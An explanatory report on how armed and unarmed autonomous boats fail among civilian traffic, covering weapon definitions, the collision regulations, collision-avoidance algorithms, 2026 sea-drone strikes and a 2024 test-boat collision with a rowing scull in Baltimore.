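# How autonomous weapons fail in civilian surroundings: traffic rules, navigation, protected places and unfamiliar conditions

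## What autonomous weapons are and what civilian surroundings demand of them

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once a person has activated it. It may be a boat, an aircraft, a ground vehicle or a loitering munition, which waits over an area and then dives on a target. Nearly all autonomous weapons have to travel through waters, skies or streets that civilians also use before they can attack. Armed forces buy them to find and hit military targets, but on the way they must also avoid running into people, as any ferry or delivery van must.

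States have not agreed on what counts as an autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that international forums have no common definition. More than 120 countries negotiated over rules in Geneva in November 2026 but did not settle on one. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), they gave themselves two more years to propose rules, which may be optional. Nearly 100 countries had pressed for binding rules soon, but the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the forum can act only if all its members agree.

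### Two working definitions

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets" without further input from an operator. Because the definition covers what a weapon can do, a weapon that a supervisor can override still counts as autonomous if it doesn't need the supervisor's input to attack.

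The directive contrasts this with a semi-autonomous weapon, which is meant to engage only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A semi-autonomous weapon may still search for, track and rank targets, time the shot and home in by itself. A specific group means something like one particular flotilla, not a general type of vessel. A boat ordered to sink the patrol craft at a given pier is therefore semi-autonomous, but the same boat with the same hardware is autonomous if it is ordered to sink any patrol craft of that class it meets.

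The International Committee of the Red Cross, in its May 2021 position, defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention. After launch, sensor readings that match a general target profile trigger the strike, so the user does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or precisely when and where. The two definitions cover most of the same machines, but sea mines count as rudimentary autonomous weapons under the Red Cross definition, while the directive excludes mines by name. The Red Cross definition is more useful for civilian surroundings, because the danger to a fishing crew comes from what the person who launched the weapon could not foresee.

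The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on 5 June, ordered a yearly review of the American directive and an update within 90 days. That deadline fell in early September, and a revised text may define the terms differently. Just Security called in July for tighter definitions rather than an overhaul, arguing that people routinely conflate terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further and treat the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to striking it, as the weapon system. This would help in cases where one program picks the target and a separate boat carries the explosive, because neither of them alone selects and attacks.

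### Steering is one thing, striking another

A craft can be autonomous in its movement while a person decides on every shot. The Corsair, a 24-foot boat from the Texan firm Saronic, shows how easily the two kinds of control are confused. It is an uncrewed surface vessel (USV), a boat or ship with nobody aboard, steered by a remote operator, its own software, or each in turn. On 8 June 2026 an Iranian drone brought down a US Army helicopter off Oman, and a Corsair picked up the two crew members. SlashGear's *How A High-Tech Boat Rescued Downed US Troops Overseas With No Crew* reports that operators set objectives and a preferred route by clicking on a screen, the software plans the path, and people still guide the boat. New Atlas' *US makes historic drone boat strike in Iran* (2026) calls the same rescue the first autonomous search-and-rescue mission. Both descriptions are defensible, because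 "autonomous" can describe a boat that plans its own path while people still guide it.

Mother Jones reports the reverse arrangement in the war between Russia and Ukraine, where many drones switch to AI control for the last 500 metres of the approach. Under the directive, such a drone is still semi-autonomous if its pilot chose the target, because software that only guides a weapon to a selected target does not make the weapon autonomous.

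The distinction matters for oversight. Directive 3000.09 does not apply to unarmed platforms, however autonomous they are. For armed platforms, it defines failure broadly, including human error, coding errors, jamming and unanticipated situations. But it tells developers to reduce only the risk of "unintended engagements", the use of force against people or objects that commanders did not mean to target. An armed boat that runs down a skiff while heading for the enemy has failed without engaging anyone. Such mishaps fall under weapon safety rules, not the directive's own measure of acceptable failure.

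### The working loop: an armed boat in a fishing ground

Suppose an armed USV has to cross a fishing ground at dusk to reach a naval target. Its software repeats a cycle of sensing, classifying, predicting, deciding, acting and reporting to an operator.

The boat has radar, cameras, a satellite receiver for its own position and a radio receiver for the identity signals that larger ships broadcast. A wooden skiff often broadcasts nothing, sits low in the water and returns a weak radar echo that waves can hide. If spray also blurs the cameras, the boat may not detect the skiff at all. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the boat may misjudge its own position and that of everything around it.

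The software next has to classify what it has detected as a buoy, a trawler, a skiff or a patrol craft. Many classifiers choose from a fixed list, so they label an object missing from the list as whatever it most resembles. The software may mistake two trawlers towing a net between them for separate boats with room to pass between them. Steering and attacking both depend on this step, so mislabeling a skiff could lead to a collision if the label is "buoy" or an attack if it is "patrol craft".

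Prediction estimates where each object will be next. The simplest method assumes that all vessels hold their course and speed, and computes the closest point of approach, which is the smallest distance two vessels will reach on that assumption. The assumption suits fishing boats poorly, because they stop to haul, double back along a line of floats, or come over for a look. There is also little time to correct a bad forecast. At 35 knots, a speed that the Corsair can reach according to SlashGear, a boat covers about 18 metres a second. If it first detects a drifting skiff at 300 metres, it has about 17 seconds to complete the remaining steps.

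Two decisions follow, and different parties may make them. One is how to manoeuvre (hold course, slow down or turn), and the other is whether to use the weapon. Either can go wrong even when the sensors work. Programmers may have given arrival time too much weight relative to a safe distance. When several boats are nearby, the traffic rules may call for opposite turns. The software may permit an attack at too low a level of confidence. The operator may also assume that the software is avoiding traffic while the software waits for a command, so that nobody is steering. The Department of Defense tries to prevent this confusion by requiring interfaces that clearly indicate which actions are up to the operator and which are up to the system.

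An autonomous weapon acts through hardware such as a rudder, a throttle or a fuze, which can fail even when the software's decision is correct. Steering gear can jam, engines can respond late, and a heavy sea can push the hull wide of a planned turn. A drone boat may then hit a skiff that its software had correctly decided to avoid. A report that a drone "malfunctioned" therefore explains very little, because the word could refer to a fault in either the software or the hardware.

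Finally, the boat reports its position, images and warnings to an operator, who may be far away and responsible for several craft. The radio link can drop, the video can lag, and the operator can miss one warning among many. The most awkward errors are those that leave no trace in the data. If the software labels a skiff as a buoy with high confidence, no alarm is triggered and the operator's screen looks normal.

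Each step uses the output of the one before, so an accident may result from a fault several steps earlier, as when salt on a lens leads to a wrong turn.

### Operating conditions and distribution shift

A system's operating conditions are the range of places, weather, traffic and targets for which its makers designed and tested it. Distribution shift is a difference between the data they used to build and test the system and what it encounters in use. This shift can occur even when the system stays within its operating conditions. A boat rated for daylight leaves its operating conditions at nightfall, which is easy to detect. But if its classifier was trained on pictures of an American harbour and the boat now works among fishing boats in the Gulf of Oman, it may still be within its stated conditions of coastal water, moderate sea and daylight. The hulls, nets and local habits are different,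 so performance may drop even though no part has broken.

Directive 3000.09 requires senior officials to approve an already approved autonomous weapon anew if its intended operating environment changes substantially, both before development and again before fielding. They must also verify that a monitoring regime is in place to catch changes in environment, data inputs and use. The Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. A weapon that cannot complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must break off or seek its operator's input. This last safeguard depends on the weapon detecting that something is wrong, and methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs have limits.

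How closely practice follows the text is uncertain. The Government Accountability Office, the audit office of the US Congress, surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects and published the results on 14 October 2026. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten said their teams had identified risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small and includes projects that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. Competent teams should find risks, so the six reports of risks are less worrying than the three "don't know" answers. Without monitoring, a distribution shift may be discovered only through an accident.

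### What a test range leaves out

On a test range, the organisers know who is present, and everyone present knows about the machine. Neither is true on a fishing ground. Traffic there ranges from tankers that need miles to stop to small boats that can turn on the spot. Their crews do not expect an uncrewed craft and may not recognise one. When mariners are unsure what another vessel will do, they commonly radio it or watch its helmsman, but an uncrewed boat gives them little information.

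Protected places add to the difficulty because they often lie next to military ones. In the Iranian city of Minab, a strike hit an elementary school beside a Revolutionary Guards naval base and killed an estimated 120 children, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The Pentagon announced an investigation. The report does not attribute the strike to an autonomous weapon, but the case shows that a school can be so close to a lawful target that a small error in position or recognition could cause a weapon to hit the school.

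Finally, autonomous weapons have no safety crew. During trials, a person on board or in a boat alongside can take over when the software makes a mistake, but on a mission the weapon has at best a remote operator, whose radio link the enemy is trying to cut.

These concerns already apply to present wars. Mother Jones cites a November 2026 UN report on Sudan, which attributes more than 80 per cent of 1,390 civilian casualties in the first half of the year to drone strikes. Some of the drones were semi-autonomous, but the figure does not separate them from the remotely controlled ones, so it cannot be used to estimate how much software contributed to the casualties.

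### Armed boats in 2026

On 12 July 2026, three American Corsair sea drones carrying explosives struck a submarine and ship maintenance facility at the Bandar Abbas naval base in Iran. U.S. Central Command's *U.S. Sea Drones Strike Submarine and Ship Maintenance Facility in Iran* (2026) describes this as the first American use of sea drones in combat. According to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Forces Use Unmanned Bomb Boat to Attack Iranian Shipyard* (2026), the video shows an attack on a pier with a gantry, apparently holding a midget submarine, and ends without an assessment of the damage. Because the attack took place in daylight, the magazine infers that the harbour had become safe enough to try out a new weapon.

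Central Command's term for the boats used in the strike, "one-way attack surface drones", does not specify how they were controlled, but press accounts went further. The headline of Crissy (2026), *US deploys autonomous 'suicide boats' in combat for first time in Iran*, calls them autonomous. The Aviationist (2026) describes them as "independently approaching" the base, but that description is based on a 25-second video, which does not show who was steering. New Atlas attributes to Central Command an approach "under autonomous control", words that do not appear in the statement it reproduces. However, in June, before the strike, NDTV reported a Pentagon official's general assurance that the department's AI does "not autonomously select or strike targets".

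Most likely, people chose the pier in advance, which is possible with a target that does not move, and software did some or all of the steering. If so, the Corsairs would be semi-autonomous weapons under the directive. This is an inference, and approval records are of little help in checking it because the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons go through the directive's review (DefenseScoop, 2026).

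Days later the US Navy used an armed boat of its own at Rim of the Pacific (RIMPAC) 2026, a large multinational exercise. The boat was a variant of the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a small, widely used USV. A GARC has also collided with a rower. The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Navy Tests Out Drone Bomb Boat for the First Time* (2026) reports that a Navy unit drove the GARC, carrying a warhead, into the side of the decommissioned assault ship Peleliu and tore a hole at the waterline, while a second GARC filmed. Neither the magazine's word "driving" nor the "autonomous" in the craft's name establishes whether a person or a program steered it.

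American military doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. The Pentagon's targeting principles, revised in April 2026, envisage systems in which AI initiates actions while humans monitor, and state that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", NDTV reports.

### How much a case can prove

There is little public evidence on armed autonomous systems among civilians, and most of what is known about their likely failures comes from related machines. The table ranks such evidence by how directly it applies to autonomous weapons.

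| Kind of case | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An armed autonomous system in use | How such a weapon fails among civilians | Often little in practice, because armed forces seldom disclose the mode of control |
| A military craft under test | Faults in hulls, sensors and software that armed versions may share | Behaviour without safety crews and under enemy interference |
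| A remotely controlled weapon that lost control | What an armed craft does, and whom it endangers, when its link or navigation fails | Whether software would choose the right target |
| A civilian autonomous vehicle | How perception and prediction fail among people who never agreed to a trial | The effects of jamming and deception, or any decision to attack |
| A simulation | Which single cause produces a failure, over many repeated runs | Anything its makers left out of the model |

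The ranking reflects how relevant each case is, not how reliable the evidence is. A thorough investigation of a civilian car crash may establish its cause beyond reasonable doubt, while a military video establishes little more than that there was an explosion. Placing a case in the ranking also requires knowing what the machine was, what mode it was in, and whether software, hardware or people failed. The GARC's hit on the Peleliu belongs with military craft under test. The Bandar Abbas case certainly involved an armed system in use, but it cannot serve as evidence of how an autonomous weapon behaves until the mode of control is public.

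## How an autonomous vessel applies the collision regulations

Crews near the armed boat in the fishing ground expect it to follow the traffic rules in the International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea, or COLREGs, which states agreed in 1972. They were written for people, such as a ship's master and crew, and leave a good deal to a seaman's judgement. A programmer has to replace that judgement with measurements and thresholds.

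### The rules that decide who moves

Most of the steering rules classify an encounter between two vessels and assign each a role. The give-way vessel must keep clear, and the stand-on vessel must hold its course and speed so that the other can predict its movement. In the table, starboard means right, port means left, and a vessel's beam is the direction at right angles to its side.

| Rule | What it requires | What software has to establish |
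|---|---|---|
| 2, responsibility | Follow the rules and ordinary good seamanship, but depart from the rules where immediate danger makes it necessary | When obedience would itself cause a collision |
| 5, look-out | Watch at all times by sight, hearing and all other suitable means | Whether the sensors have missed something |
| 8, avoiding action | Act in ample time, make changes that others will notice, pass at a safe distance | How early, how large and how far |
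| 13, overtaking | A vessel coming up from more than 22.5 degrees behind another's beam keeps clear | The other vessel's heading |
| 14, head-on | Two power-driven vessels on nearly opposite courses both turn to starboard | How close to opposite is close enough |
| 15, crossing | A power-driven vessel with another on its starboard side keeps clear and avoids crossing ahead | Which side the other vessel is on |
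| 16, give-way vessel | Take early and substantial action | Whether the action is large enough to work |
| 17, stand-on vessel | Hold course and speed at first, act later if the other vessel does not | When the other vessel has failed to act |
| 18, vessel types | Power-driven vessels keep clear of vessels that are fishing, sailing, out of command or unable to manoeuvre freely | What the other vessel is doing |
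| 19, restricted visibility | No vessel has stand-on status, and all proceed with caution | Whether the vessels can see each other |

Rule 17 is especially hard to program because the stand-on boat's duty changes as the vessels approach each other. The boat must at first keep its course and speed. It may act once the other vessel is plainly failing to keep clear, and it must act when the other vessel can no longer prevent a collision by itself. The rule gives no distance for either change. A boat that acts too soon may turn into the path of a vessel that was about to give way.

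The roles also depend on visibility. Rules 11 to 18 apply only to vessels in sight of one another, which Rule 3 limits to cases where one "can be observed visually from the other". In fog, Rule 19 applies instead. Two boats tracking each other by radar a mile apart must both take avoiding action if a close approach is developing, although in clear air one of them might have to hold its course. Software therefore needs a measure of visibility as well as a radar track. Rule 3 leaves open whether observation by camera counts as observing "visually".

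*Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2026) compares the available sensors and finds different weaknesses in each. Rain, haze, glare and darkness degrade ordinary camera images. Long-wave radar works well in bad weather, but it can't tell two objects apart unless their distances from it differ by at least 10 to 30 metres, so it can miss small boats or merge them. The Automatic Identification System (AIS), the radio service by which ships report their identity, position and course, is largely unaffected by weather, but crews can switch it off or send false data.

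### Closest approach in numbers

Before it can apply any of these rules, the software must decide whether a risk of collision exists. The usual test is the closest point of approach. Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues (2026), in *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems*, give the standard formulas. Let **r** be the boat's own position minus the other vessel's, and **v** its own velocity minus the other's, each with an east part and a north part. Then:

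Time to closest approach: t = −(**r** · **v**) / (**v** · **v**)

Distance at closest approach: d = |**r** + **v**t|

The dot means multiplying the two east parts, multiplying the two north parts and adding the results. The vertical bars mean the length of the resulting line. A negative time means the vessels have already passed their closest point.

Suppose an uncrewed boat is heading north at 20 knots. A ferry is 3 nautical miles east and 3 nautical miles north of it, heading west at the same speed. Then **r** is (−3, −3) nautical miles and **v** is (20, 20) knots. The time to closest approach is 120 / 800 = 0.15 hours, or 9 minutes, and the distance at that point is zero, so the two will collide. The ferry is on the boat's starboard side, so the boat must give way under Rule 15.

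If the boat immediately turns 30 degrees to starboard and keeps its speed, **v** becomes (30, 17.3) knots. The closest approach now comes after 7.1 minutes at a distance of about 1.1 miles, and the boat passes behind the ferry. A 30-degree turn to port gives the same closest distance but takes the boat across the ferry's bow. The formula gives no reason to prefer either turn, so the choice depends on Rule 15, which requires the give-way vessel to avoid crossing ahead.

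The timing and size of a turn matter as much as its direction. If the boat waits six minutes before making the same 30-degree turn to starboard, it clears the ferry by only 0.37 miles. If it turns at once but by only 5 degrees, it clears the ferry by 0.18 miles, and the ferry's crew may not notice the turn. This is why Rule 8 requires early and visible action. All these figures are optimistic, because they ignore the time the boat needs to turn and assume that the ferry keeps its course and speed.

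### How a heading error switches the roles

In the ferry example, a moderate error in the ferry's estimated heading would not change who must give way. In other positions, even a small error can. Suppose the uncrewed boat is coming up fast on a small cargo boat that makes 5 knots, from behind and to its right. Based on the cargo boat's estimated heading, the uncrewed boat lies 110 degrees clockwise from the cargo boat's bow. Rule 13 sets the border between crossing and overtaking at 22.5 degrees behind the beam, or 112.5 degrees from the bow. At 110 degrees the boats are crossing, and the cargo boat must give way because the uncrewed boat is on its starboard side. But if the cargo boat is really pointing 5 degrees further to port, the angle is 115 degrees, so the uncrewed boat is overtaking and must keep clear.

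Errors of this size are easy to make. If a program infers course from successive radar positions and misplaces the cargo boat sideways by just 15 metres over a minute, it gives the boat a false sideways speed of half a knot. At 5 knots, that shifts the estimated course by almost 6 degrees. Liu and colleagues put the bearing resolution of the finer type of ship's radar at 0.5 to 1 degree, which spans 65 to 130 metres at a range of 4 miles. Averaging many sweeps reduces the error but takes time. Currents add another error because they push a vessel sideways, so it travels in a slightly different direction from the one it points in, and Rule 13 depends on where it points.

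The worst outcome is that both vessels hold their course. The autonomous boat's software classes the encounter as a crossing, so the boat stands on, while the skipper of the cargo boat looks back, sees a boat overtaking and also stands on. To prevent this, Rule 13 requires any vessel in doubt about whether it is overtaking to assume that it is. A programmer can apply the same principle by moving the border from 112.5 degrees to, for example, 100. The autonomous boat will then sometimes give way when it should have stood on. That is usually the safer mistake, although the two vessels can still turn into each other if both manoeuvre.

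### Choosing a manoeuvre

Once it has assigned the roles, the software must pick a course and speed. One family of algorithms does this by weighing several objectives at once. Kyle Woerner developed a version in his doctoral work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, completed in 2016. The program scores every available combination of heading and speed against each objective, such as reaching the next waypoint or obeying the crossing rule. It then multiplies the scores by weights, adds them up and takes the combination with the highest total. The result is easy to inspect because engineers can see which objective prevailed.

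This method fails when the weights are badly chosen. Suppose holding course scores 0.2 for safety and 1.0 for progress, while a 30-degree turn scores 0.9 and 0.6. With equal weights, the turn wins by 1.5 to 1.2. If the programmer doubles the weight on progress, holding course wins by 2.2 to 2.1, and the boat continues towards the ferry. A hard limit on how close the boat can come to other vessels would prevent this, but in crowded water there may be no course that satisfies it.

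*COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (Patil, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) uses velocity obstacles, a geometric method. It shrinks the autonomous vessel to a point and enlarges the other vessel by the same amount. Every relative velocity that points at the enlarged vessel leads to a collision if neither vessel changes course, and together these velocities form a cone. Shifting the cone by the other vessel's velocity gives the velocities that the autonomous vessel must avoid. The collision regulations determine on which side of the cone the vessel must pass, and the program selects the permitted velocity closest to the vessel's preferred velocity.

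Patil and colleagues also allow for sensor error. Uncertainty about the other vessel's position widens the cone, and uncertainty about its velocity thickens it. In the ferry example, with a safety radius of half a mile, the cone extends about 7 degrees to either side of the line to the ferry. A position error of 0.2 miles raises that to 9.5 degrees. The method covers shallow water with circles and treats each one as a stationary obstacle. The team tested it in simulated encounters among several vessels and reported safe manoeuvres that complied with the rules.

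Velocity obstacles fail when the assumption of constant velocity is wrong, as it often is near fishing boats. They also fail when the cones leave no permitted velocity, in which case Patil and colleagues have the vessel slow down and stop. A heavy vessel cannot stop at once, so it may spend a long time at velocities that the cones forbid, and stopping in a ferry's path does not remove the risk of collision. Because the program keeps only one side of each cone, it may also find no solution when a safe gap exists.

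Model predictive control plans further ahead. The program simulates many sequences of commands, scores each one, carries out the first command of the best sequence and then repeats the calculation. As Patil and colleagues point out, the computation required grows with the number of vessels and the length of the forecast. The program can also predict possible danger across so much of the water that it finds no safe plan and the vessel freezes.

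*Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (Trevisan, Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) describes a program meant to solve the freezing problem for small craft in Amsterdam's canals. Ten times a second, the program draws 1,000 candidate command sequences and simulates the next ten seconds under each. It then averages the sequences, giving the most weight to those with the lowest penalties. A simulated collision adds 2,000 penalty points and a breach of a traffic rule adds 100. The program's new feature is that it also plans for the other boat, assuming that boat is minimising the same penalties. Its planned course can therefore leave the other boat to do its share of the avoiding.

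The table gives the number of successful simulated runs, with the number of rule violations during those runs in brackets. The four-vessel column combines three canal maps.

| Planner | Head-on, 100 runs | Crossing, 100 runs | Four vessels, 60 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans for all boats, without knowing their goals | 100 (0) | 100 (0) | 60 (3) |
| Same program, but expects the others to hold course | 92 (48) | 98 (11) | 42 (112) |
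| Older optimisation-based planner | 52 (4) | 74 (38) | Not tested |

The middle row is the most informative, because both versions received the same positions and speeds. In a quarter of the head-on runs, the boats whose planners assumed the other would hold course both turned to port, the wrong side. Most of the older planner's failures were deadlocks, in which its rule-keeping pushed the boats apart until neither could proceed.

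Trevisan and colleagues then tested the planner on two real boats at an outdoor site of Delft University of Technology. They ran ten head-on and ten crossing encounters without a collision or a rule violation. The boats were 90 centimetres long, weighed about 15 kilograms and moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Both ran the same planner and exchanged positions and speeds over WiFi, so the trial did not test detection. The software included two rules, turning to starboard when meeting head-on and giving way to a vessel on the starboard side when crossing.

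The trial shows that the planner copes with wind, waves and imperfect positioning on a small onboard computer. It would need a great deal of further work before it could be used on an armed boat at sea. In ten seconds the model boats travel 3 metres, while a boat at 20 knots travels about 100. With a ten-second forecast, the boat in the ferry example would first detect the danger ten seconds before impact. A longer forecast requires more computing, and planning is already too slow with five vessels. With 2,000 candidate sequences, it took 81 milliseconds for two vessels and 212 for five, while ten updates a second allow only 100 milliseconds each.

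The last family, reinforcement learning, does not use an explicit plan. A program steers through a very large number of simulated encounters, receives rewards for safe passages and penalties for collisions, and gradually adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. The finished program is fast and can perform manoeuvres that nobody wrote down. Patil and colleagues object that the method needs large amounts of training data and that engineers cannot easily see why the program acts as it does. Trevisan and colleagues add that common versions do not transfer to different craft and offer no theoretical guarantee against collision. If the training never included two trawlers with a net between them, the method does not ensure that the boat will go around the pair.

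### Words without numbers, lights and sounds

These algorithms cannot use a phrase like "ample time", so a programmer has to supply a number. The right number depends on the vessels. Six minutes may be generous for two launches that can turn on the spot and far too little for a loaded tanker. The rules leave this decision to seamanship, and courts judge it afterwards.

The Delft software shows how much freedom this gives the programmer. Rule 14 covers "nearly reciprocal" courses. Trevisan and colleagues counted courses as head-on if they were within about 57 degrees of exactly opposite in the simulations, and within about 30 degrees in the outdoor trials. The software checked the rules within a radius of 6 metres in simulation and 12 metres on the water. These settings may be sensible for each case, but they mean that "no rule violations" refers to the programmers' version of the rules, and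 a mariner might judge the same encounter differently.

An autonomous vessel must also recognize the lights and shapes that tell other vessels what a boat is doing. By day, a vessel engaged in fishing hoists two cones with their points together. At night, a trawler shows a green light above a white one, and other fishing vessels show red above white. Suppose a trawler with its nets out approaches from the port side of an uncrewed boat. If the camera misses the cones, the software treats the encounter as an ordinary crossing in which the trawler must give way. Rule 18 actually requires the uncrewed boat to keep clear, so the missed signal reverses the roles, as the heading error did. A boat that only trails a few trolling lines does not count as fishing under the rules.

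Vessels use sound signals to communicate their intentions. One short blast means "I am turning to starboard", and five or more signal doubt about what the other vessel is doing. To use these signals, an uncrewed boat needs microphones that work over its own engine and the wind, and software that can tell which vessel made the sound. It also has to make the signals itself. The operators of an armed boat meant to arrive unnoticed have good reason to keep it dark and silent, which deprives other crews of the lights and sounds they rely on. The planners from Patil's and Trevisan's teams use positions and velocities, not lights or sounds.

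### Several vessels at once

The give-way and stand-on rules describe encounters between two vessels, and they can conflict when there are three. Suppose the ferry example also includes a motor yacht 3 miles west and 3 miles north of the uncrewed boat, heading east at 20 knots. All three vessels will meet at the same point in nine minutes. The uncrewed boat must give way to the ferry on its starboard side and stand on for the yacht on its port side, but it cannot both turn and hold its course. The 30-degree turn to starboard is safe here because it keeps the boat about 1.1 miles from each of the others if they hold course. A human officer would make the turn and regard it as good seamanship under Rule 2, but a program that checks the rules pair by pair would record a breach of Rule 17.

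When several vessels pose a collision risk, a simple approach is to deal with the most dangerous one first. Sitorus and colleagues built a collision-avoidance system of this type to find its failures. The system calculates a risk score for each threatening vessel. The score rises as the time and distance to closest approach shrink and as the closing speed grows. The system then responds only to the vessel with the highest score, by cutting to half throttle and making a fixed turn to starboard. It recalculates the scores after a set interval.

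In the stress test, a second program trained by reinforcement learning steered two other ships to try to cause a collision. It could give each ship up to five new waypoints, and the design rewarded smooth courses so that the ships would not simply chase the vessel under test. The system under test collided in 68 of 100 traffic situations, and the collision rate averaged 66.8 per cent over five training runs. In the remaining situations, the two ships were sometimes too slow or too far away to reach the vessel.

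The test shows that two ships on plausible courses are enough to defeat a system that handles threats one after another, since each turn away from one can lead towards the other. The figure of 68 per cent is not a collision rate for ordinary traffic, because real ships do not cooperate to cause accidents, and Sitorus and colleagues chose a system with a known weakness. However, an enemy could steer decoys in this way against an armed boat.

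A test program that has learned the habits of one version of a system can make the next version look much better than it is. In a follow-up experiment, the researchers changed the system so that it turned to port instead of starboard, and the attackers' success fell from 68 to 19 per cent. The new version was hardly safer, since attackers that had trained against both versions caused collisions in 55 per cent of cases. The drop in the attackers' success also illustrates that learned behaviour may transfer badly after a small change in its surroundings, which is a reason for caution about steering a boat by reinforcement learning.

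### People who break the rules

Skippers take shortcuts, misjudge distances and look away. Rule 17 allows for this by letting the stand-on vessel, which normally keeps its course and speed, act when the other vessel fails to give way. To apply the rule, an autonomous vessel's software has to infer from a few seconds of movement whether the other skipper is reacting late, doesn't know the rules or is about to turn.

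Planners that rely on cooperation can fail when another vessel breaks the rules. The Delft program assumes that the other boat minimises the same cost function, including its penalty for breaking rules. Trevisan and colleagues acknowledge that a human may not, and cite their earlier work, in which the boat stopped for a rule-breaking vessel and continued after it had passed. Stopping suits a canal boat at walking pace, but at 20 knots in open water it takes longer and may confuse a third vessel that expected the boat to hold its course and speed. Planning for the worst from every vessel brings back the problem of the boat that freezes in traffic. A reasonable compromise is to plan for cooperation while always keeping one escape route that works without it, though dense traffic may leave no such route.

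### Vessel or weapon, and who keeps the look-out

All of this assumes that the rules bind an armed boat with nobody aboard. Rule 3 defines a vessel as any watercraft "used or capable of being used" for transport on water, with no requirement for a crew. An article published by the U.S. Naval Institute concludes that uncrewed boats are therefore vessels and, in most cases, ordinary power-driven ones. They are not entitled to the privileges of a vessel "not under command", because remote control with its usual delay is how they normally operate, not a breakdown.

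Fletcher, Lesse and colleagues (2025), in *Uncrewed and Autonomous Systems*, compared Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and found that all five treat uncrewed craft as ships or vessels in at least some circumstances. The United Kingdom registered 23 uncrewed craft in 2021. In 2002, a Canadian federal court held, in a case about an uncrewed submersible, that a craft can be a vessel without a crew on board. Fletcher and colleagues caution that the practice of five states does not establish a worldwide custom.

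It is less clear whether the regulations apply to an autonomous boat carrying explosives. Sparrow and Lucas (2016), in *When Robots Rule the Waves?*, ask whether armed autonomous craft are "vessels" or "weapons", and compare an autonomous torpedo, which nobody expects to give way to a ferry, to a swimming mine. A boat on a one-way attack also resembles a munition more than a ship, and its owner might argue that only the law of war governs it. But the definition of a vessel in Rule 3 depends on what a craft can do. A Corsair, the type of boat that struck Bandar Abbas, had carried two rescued aircrew a month before that strike, so the design is capable of transport. Rule 1 applies the regulations to all vessels on the high seas and makes no general exception for armed ones. The better view is that such a boat is a vessel at least until it begins its attack, and on the way there it poses the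 same danger to a ferry however it is classified.

If the boat is a vessel, it must keep a look-out under Rule 5, but the sources disagree about whether that requires a person on board. The U.S. Naval Institute article concedes that the text does not require one but argues that the maritime community has always read it that way. In the *Ariadne* case of 1872, the US Supreme Court called the look-out's duty one of the "highest importance". In 2011 an English judge held that electronic aids do not replace a good visual look-out. The article's strongest argument relies on the words "at all times" in Rule 5. A satellite link that drops out cannot provide a continuous watch, however good the cameras are.

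Fletcher and colleagues argue instead that a remote operator with suitable sensors may satisfy the rule, since crews already "see" by radar and "hear" through loudspeakers. But they expect courts to hold remote operators and software to the same standard as a sailor on the bridge, and to punish overreliance on technology. Supporters of automation can also point to estimates, cited in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025), that human error accounts for 89 to 96 per cent of collisions. These figures do not prove that software would do better, since they describe ships on which humans made nearly all the decisions.

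The old cases are weaker precedents than they seem, because they concerned crewed ships that kept a poor watch or none. The courts did not have to choose between a sailor on deck and an operator with an all-round camera. A remote look-out seems defensible if the link is reliable and the operator has only one boat to watch. An armed boat whose link an enemy has jammed is much harder to justify, because nobody is watching and the owner would have to argue that software alone can make the "full appraisal" that Rule 5 requires.

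US law lets people sue the government for damage caused by its public vessels. If an uncrewed Navy vessel lacked the look-out required by Rule 5 and was in a collision, the *Ariadne* precedent would probably require the Navy to prove that the missing look-out did not contribute. Other states have also used the argument against American craft. China seized an underwater drone in 2016 and Iran seized a surface drone in 2022, and both claimed to be protecting shipping. They returned the craft, though Navy specialists reported that the one Iran held came back without sensitive camera equipment. Even if the drones did break Rule 5, that would not automatically entitle another state to seize them. The United States regards its government craft as immune, and Fletcher and colleagues note that other states may not seize uncrewed vessels in violation of the law of the sea.

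New rules could settle part of the dispute. The U.S. Naval Institute article suggests requiring every uncrewed boat to carry an all-round infrared camera and a microphone tuned to ships' sound signals, and setting rules for how crewed and uncrewed vessels should behave towards each other. The International Maritime Organization, the UN agency for shipping, had scheduled a code for autonomous ships for adoption in May 2026, according to Zhang and colleagues. That code is voluntary, so it cannot by itself change what Rule 5 requires.

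## Collisions and loss of control in trials of autonomous boats

On 7 August 2024 an autonomous military boat being tested in Baltimore ran into a rowing scull and cut it in half. Three days later a motor yacht ran over an uncrewed research boat on Lake Erie. American investigators have published findings on both accidents, so the evidence is firmer than most evidence about uncrewed boats among civilians. Neither boat had collision avoidance running, so the accidents did not test the planning methods described above.

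### The rowing scull in Baltimore

The boat in Baltimore was a 16-foot GARC, the type whose armed variant later tore a hole in the Peleliu. It was on a 72-hour test on the Patapsco River. According to Professional Mariner's *Autonomous vessel was in test mode when it struck rowing scull*, the test required the team to disable the anti-collision system, and a reduced crew observed from a separate boat just north of the collision site. The rower jumped into the river moments before the impact. The 27-foot scull, from a local rowing club, was a total loss.

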